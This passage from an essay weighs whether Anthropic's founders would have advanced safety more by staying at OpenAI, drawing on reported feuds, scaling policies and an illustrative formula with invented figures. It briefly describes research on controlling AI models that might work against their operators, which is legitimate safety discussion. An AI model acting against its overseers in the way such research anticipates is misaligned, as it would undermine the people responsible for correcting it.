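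If it did, Amodei was asking for control of people and departments, not for a particular safeguard. Brockman was a co-founder and the chairman, so agreeing would have been a major concession for Altman. Altman didn't refuse, which suggests that he wanted to keep Amodei. But he didn't agree either, and the whole group left, which suggests that he thought Amodei was asking for too much. He might have accepted a smaller demand, such as a minimum testing period before each release. Nobody quoted on the quarrel mentions a demand like that, although Amodei told Fridman that there had been a lot of discussion about exactly how to do the Microsoft deal.

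Personal conflict would have made a second attempt harder. The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey interviewed current and former employees of both companies about the split, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*. According to The Decoder's summary of her account, Amodei tried to minimise Brockman's influence in the fight over the language models and repeatedly felt sidelined over recognition and access to important meetings, including one with Barack Obama.

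Hvylya, a news site that also retold Hagey's investigation, reported that Altman summoned the two siblings to a meeting and accused them of scheming against him by getting other staff to complain about him to the board. When another executive came in and denied knowing anything about it, Altman denied making the accusation, and the siblings started shouting at him.

These are second-hand accounts of what people remember of a feud, and some of those people still work for one side or the other. If the scene happened, though, the founders' solidarity had a drawback, because Altman seems to have regarded the Amodeis as a faction while they still worked for him. Later safety leaders had too few allies to look like one.

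### Why Amodei stopped arguing

Amodei has become blunter about his reasons. In 2024 he denied to Fridman that the group had left because it disliked the Microsoft deal or commercialisation. The group had built GPT-3, the model OpenAI sold, and he had helped sell it. He said the disagreement was about how to bring powerful AI into the world cautiously and honestly. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said his group had not felt that OpenAI's leadership took seriously the need to build AI safely.

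By June 2026, Dario Amodei was citing dishonesty as a reason he left OpenAI. In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he said that he and OpenAI's leaders had disagreed about safety, but that this alone was "not sufficient to leave". He said that people at Anthropic disagreed with him too, and that it had been hard to stay at OpenAI because he felt he could not trust the people he worked for.

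On this account, the founders might have achieved less by staying than it seems. They could have compromised with Altman on how long to test a model, but his promise of longer testing would have meant little if they didn't expect him to keep it. They would have needed a different chief executive or a board willing to enforce the promise. Sutskever came to much the same view three years later, which led to the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

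Amodei also argued against trying to change an organisation from below. He told Fridman that it is "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision". He thought it better to leave with people you trust, run a company on your own principles and do well enough that others copy you. He thought a working example would be far more compelling to the other company than an employee arguing with the boss. The Decoder reported Amodei as saying that, although he had led the GPT-3 project, the key decisions about governance, safety studies and release strategy came from the top.

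Amodei is far from neutral. Anthropic announced a confidential filing to sell shares to the public on 1 June 2026, about two weeks before Bloomberg published the interview, and a reputation as the honest AI company is worth money to it. He has also spent years building a rival to OpenAI, which gives him a reason to believe that staying was hopeless. His remark about GPT-3 reduces his share of the blame for how OpenAI released it. But Sutskever also accused Altman of dishonesty, and he had no wish to help Amodei, whose conditions he thought were unfair.

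Amodei's complaint also fits the experience of later safety staff, who had a good deal of freedom to choose their research while executives decided when to release models. The founders' influence was probably just as uneven. Amodei persuaded Christiano to use real people's ratings in the work that led to ChatGPT's training method, but by his own account he did not have the final say on how OpenAI released the model whose development he had led.

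### The case for staying

Leike arrived at OpenAI around the time Amodei left, and three years later he joined Amodei at Anthropic. Schulman also left OpenAI for Anthropic. Both evidently thought the founders would treat their research better than OpenAI had. If Amodei had still been OpenAI's vice president of research in 2023, Leike could have taken his requests for chips to him. Leike might then have stayed, and so might some of the people who left after him.

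Sutskever would also have had more allies inside OpenAI if the founders had stayed. In 2023 he relied on three outside directors and on screenshots from Murati, who turned out to want Altman back. If Amodei had still worked there, the board could have offered the staff a successor they knew, instead of approaching a competitor the day after it fired Altman. Some researchers might have sided with Amodei, which would have made it less likely that nearly all the staff would threaten to leave with Altman.

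That alliance would have been shaky, though. Sutskever told the lawyers that he was very unhappy about the idea of Anthropic's leaders taking over OpenAI. If Dario Amodei did ask to run all of research, he was asking to take over responsibilities that he and Sutskever then shared. And if Murati's story about Altman setting her against Daniela Amodei is true, two potential allies were at odds while both still worked at OpenAI. By 2023 these people agreed about what was wrong with Altman but not about who should replace him.

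*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) makes a more modest argument for staying that does not depend on rank. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies how companies can use AI models safely even if the models might be working against them. He imagines a careless, rushed AI company where only ten employees take seriously the risk that its models will turn on the people running them. These employees have little political capital. Their work has to use few resources and must not slow anybody else down, or colleagues will undo it. The company keeps them because letting them work is easier than firing them.

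Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could still substantially reduce the danger, and writes that "ten is much better than zero". He usually advises safety staff not to leave a company that has very few of them. He doesn't give the same advice about Anthropic, because so many people there would try to put safety measures in place that one more adds less.

Readers who replied to the post disputed how much such people could do. One, drawing on experience at Google, thought that almost every useful measure affects other people's work. Shlegeris had imagined the ten with 3% of the company's computing power, but this reader estimated about 0.3%. Ten people are 1% of a research staff of 1,000, and the reader cut that figure because the company would value their work less than other teams'. Another reader pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team, which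 is plausible because the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023 and OpenAI was growing fast.

Most of these objections would not have applied to the founders in 2020, because they ran the research and didn't depend on other teams for information. But Shlegeris's method requires people to avoid confrontation, and the Amodeis had already had one. His advice fits someone like Campbell or Kokotajlo better than a vice president whom the chief executive suspects of plotting.

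### Reasons to expect little

If the Anthropic founders had stayed, Altman would still have been chief executive and Microsoft would still have been the main investor. Microsoft put an early GPT-4 into Bing despite OpenAI's warnings. The safety board did not overrule it, and a vice president of research at OpenAI could not have done so either. Sutskever had a vote on OpenAI's board, which none of the Anthropic founders had, and his team still did not get its computing power.

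The founders' standing would also have declined. A threat by eight people to leave together loses force in a company that hires hundreds of engineers a year, and they could carry it out only once. Altman could have left a demand unanswered, as Sutskever believed he did, or reduced their responsibilities, as OpenAI did with Madry and Brundage. What happened to the safety leaders who stayed is a fair guide, since they were also respected and the company no longer needed them.

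Amodei himself gave a reason to think that staying could have done harm when he asked Fridman how safety could be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". If OpenAI was already using safety to attract researchers in 2020, keeping eight well-known believers in it would have made that pitch more convincing. They were also among the people best at making models more capable, and OpenAI would have kept that talent if they had stayed. Some critics in the AI safety community blame them for the push to scale up GPT models in the first place.

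On the other hand, if the founders had stayed, OpenAI might have had no close rival and felt able to take its time. That depends on how Anthropic affected OpenAI from outside.

### What leaving did to OpenAI

The clearest effect was on the launch of ChatGPT. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), which Inside Retail republished, cites four people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI heard rumours in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told his staff to release a competing product as fast as they could, and one person remembered that they suddenly had "to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November.

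Schulman and others had been working on chat tools for some time, and officials had considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. If the sources are right, the rumour brought the launch forward by three or four months. They are anonymous, but there are four of them and the dates fit. They didn't describe OpenAI dropping any safety tests to meet the schedule. The bigger consequence was that the commercial race started earlier.

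Anthropic wasn't yet selling the chatbot that worried Altman. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to set off a race. The delay didn't prevent a race, because word that Claude existed was enough to start one. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, there would have been no Claude, although a rumour from Google might have had the same effect a few months later.

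The evidence that Anthropic made OpenAI more careful is mostly about written policies. Anthropic was the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which commits a developer to stricter security and release measures as its models reach set levels of danger. Amodei claims that the other companies followed within a few months. OpenAI published the beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In the text held by AGORA, OpenAI credits other organisations for contributing, "for example, via publishing Responsible Scaling Policies". This acknowledgement from a competitor is better evidence than Amodei's claims about his own company.

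OpenAI might still have adopted a framework without Anthropic's example. In the same document, OpenAI described the framework as another way of meeting the voluntary safety commitments it had made in July 2023. By Kokotajlo's account, OpenAI's safety staff already had a plan of this kind in 2022, before Anthropic published its policy. Anthropic probably affected when OpenAI adopted a framework, and perhaps how ambitious it was.

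OpenAI went further in one respect than Anthropic, the company it was following. SaferAI, which assessed the beta framework, noted that OpenAI aimed to repeat its safety tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubled, whereas Anthropic did so each time it quadrupled. Under Anthropic's rule, a model's effective computing power could triple without a new test, and SaferAI pointed to research in which a fivefold increase was enough for an ability to emerge fully. Amodei hoped for this kind of outcome when he spoke of a "race to the top", in which companies compete to adopt good practices and it doesn't matter who wins.

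Amodei's other example is weaker. He told Fridman that the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, had a lot in common with Anthropic's "constitution", a list of written principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Fridman believed that Schulman had worked on the Model Spec at OpenAI. The documents are similar, but Amodei gave no other evidence of copying, and a company that trains models on human ratings has its own reasons to write down what raters should prefer.

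Competition can also lower standards. A 2025 clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards when a rival has none. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats from advanced AI, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Anthropic won't trigger the clause as long as its safeguards are comparable, but it can't stop another company from triggering it. Amodei seems to accept that one careful rival is not enough. He told Bloomberg that the companies that don't do the right thing on their own will follow once a majority of the industry does.

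There is also little sign that competition for staff made OpenAI more careful. Anthropic hired two OpenAI heads of alignment in a row, and OpenAI closed another safety team that autumn. According to Reuters, Anthropic's rapid growth had demoralised some OpenAI employees by 2026. OpenAI's chief revenue officer tried to reassure them by saying that Anthropic's figures were inflated, and OpenAI put more people and money into its coding product. As the two companies raced to go public first, Altman also clashed with his chief financial officer over how soon OpenAI could be ready, three people said. Altman has said publicly that he did not want to rush.

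People who worry about AI risk have argued for years about whether Anthropic has done more good than harm. Riggs (2024), in *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?*, thought Claude 3 was unlikely to make OpenAI release its next model sooner. He believed that Anthropic had been good for OpenAI's alignment research and public commitments, but allowed that a smaller lead might make OpenAI spend less on alignment. Reuters' account of ChatGPT's launch, published two years later, shows that at least one release did come sooner. Harsher critics hold that another strong competitor makes every company hurry, and that Anthropic's staff have too much money at stake to judge this fairly. Some of these critics would accept that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and still wish it did not exist.

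### The positions in numbers

The formula from the earlier comparison, k × s − e, can show where these people disagree. Here s is the points of caution that the stayers added at OpenAI, k is the founders' leverage relative to the stayers', and e is Anthropic's effect. All the figures below are invented, and none of these people has put numbers on their view.

| View | k | s | e | Gain from staying |
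|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large group, in place early, would have gone much further than the stayers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Altman and the investors limited everyone equally | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shlegeris's reasoning: a few insiders do useful things, and each extra one adds less | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Amodei: arguing inside achieves little, and rivals copy good practice | 1 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Anthropic's critics: arguing inside achieves little, and rivalry makes everyone hurry | 1 | 1 | −5 | 6 |

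Amodei and the harshest critics of his company could agree completely about OpenAI and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about e, Anthropic's effect on the industry. This disagreement matters more the less the stayers achieved. If the stayers' achievement s is 1, tripling the founders' leverage adds only two points, while changing the sign of e moves the result by ten. Anyone who thinks the safety leaders of 2021 to 2024 achieved almost nothing should therefore give less weight to how senior the founders were and more to what Anthropic did to the industry.

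A single value of e also leaves out how it changed over time. The rumour about Claude pushed e below zero in November 2022, and a year later Anthropic's scaling policy probably pushed it above zero. The founders' leverage would also have fallen as OpenAI grew. If k was 3, s was 2 and e was −4 in 2022, staying would have gained OpenAI 10 points that year. If k was 1, s was 2 and e was 3 in 2024, staying would have lost OpenAI a point. One could reasonably think the founders should have stayed two more years and then left, though a rival that started in 2023 would have been much further behind and easier to ignore.

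The formula also separates two effects that Amodei described as working together. He told Fridman that when Anthropic published its scaling policy, individuals at other companies pushed harder to get something similar adopted there. If that happened at OpenAI, Anthropic's example accounts for some of what the stayers and later joiners achieved. If the stayers added 5 points, for example, and won 2 of those by pointing to Anthropic, they would have added only 3 without it. Founders with twice the stayers' leverage would then have added 6 points, not 10, and OpenAI would have lost the 2 points won through Anthropic's example, so the gain from staying falls from 10 points to 4.
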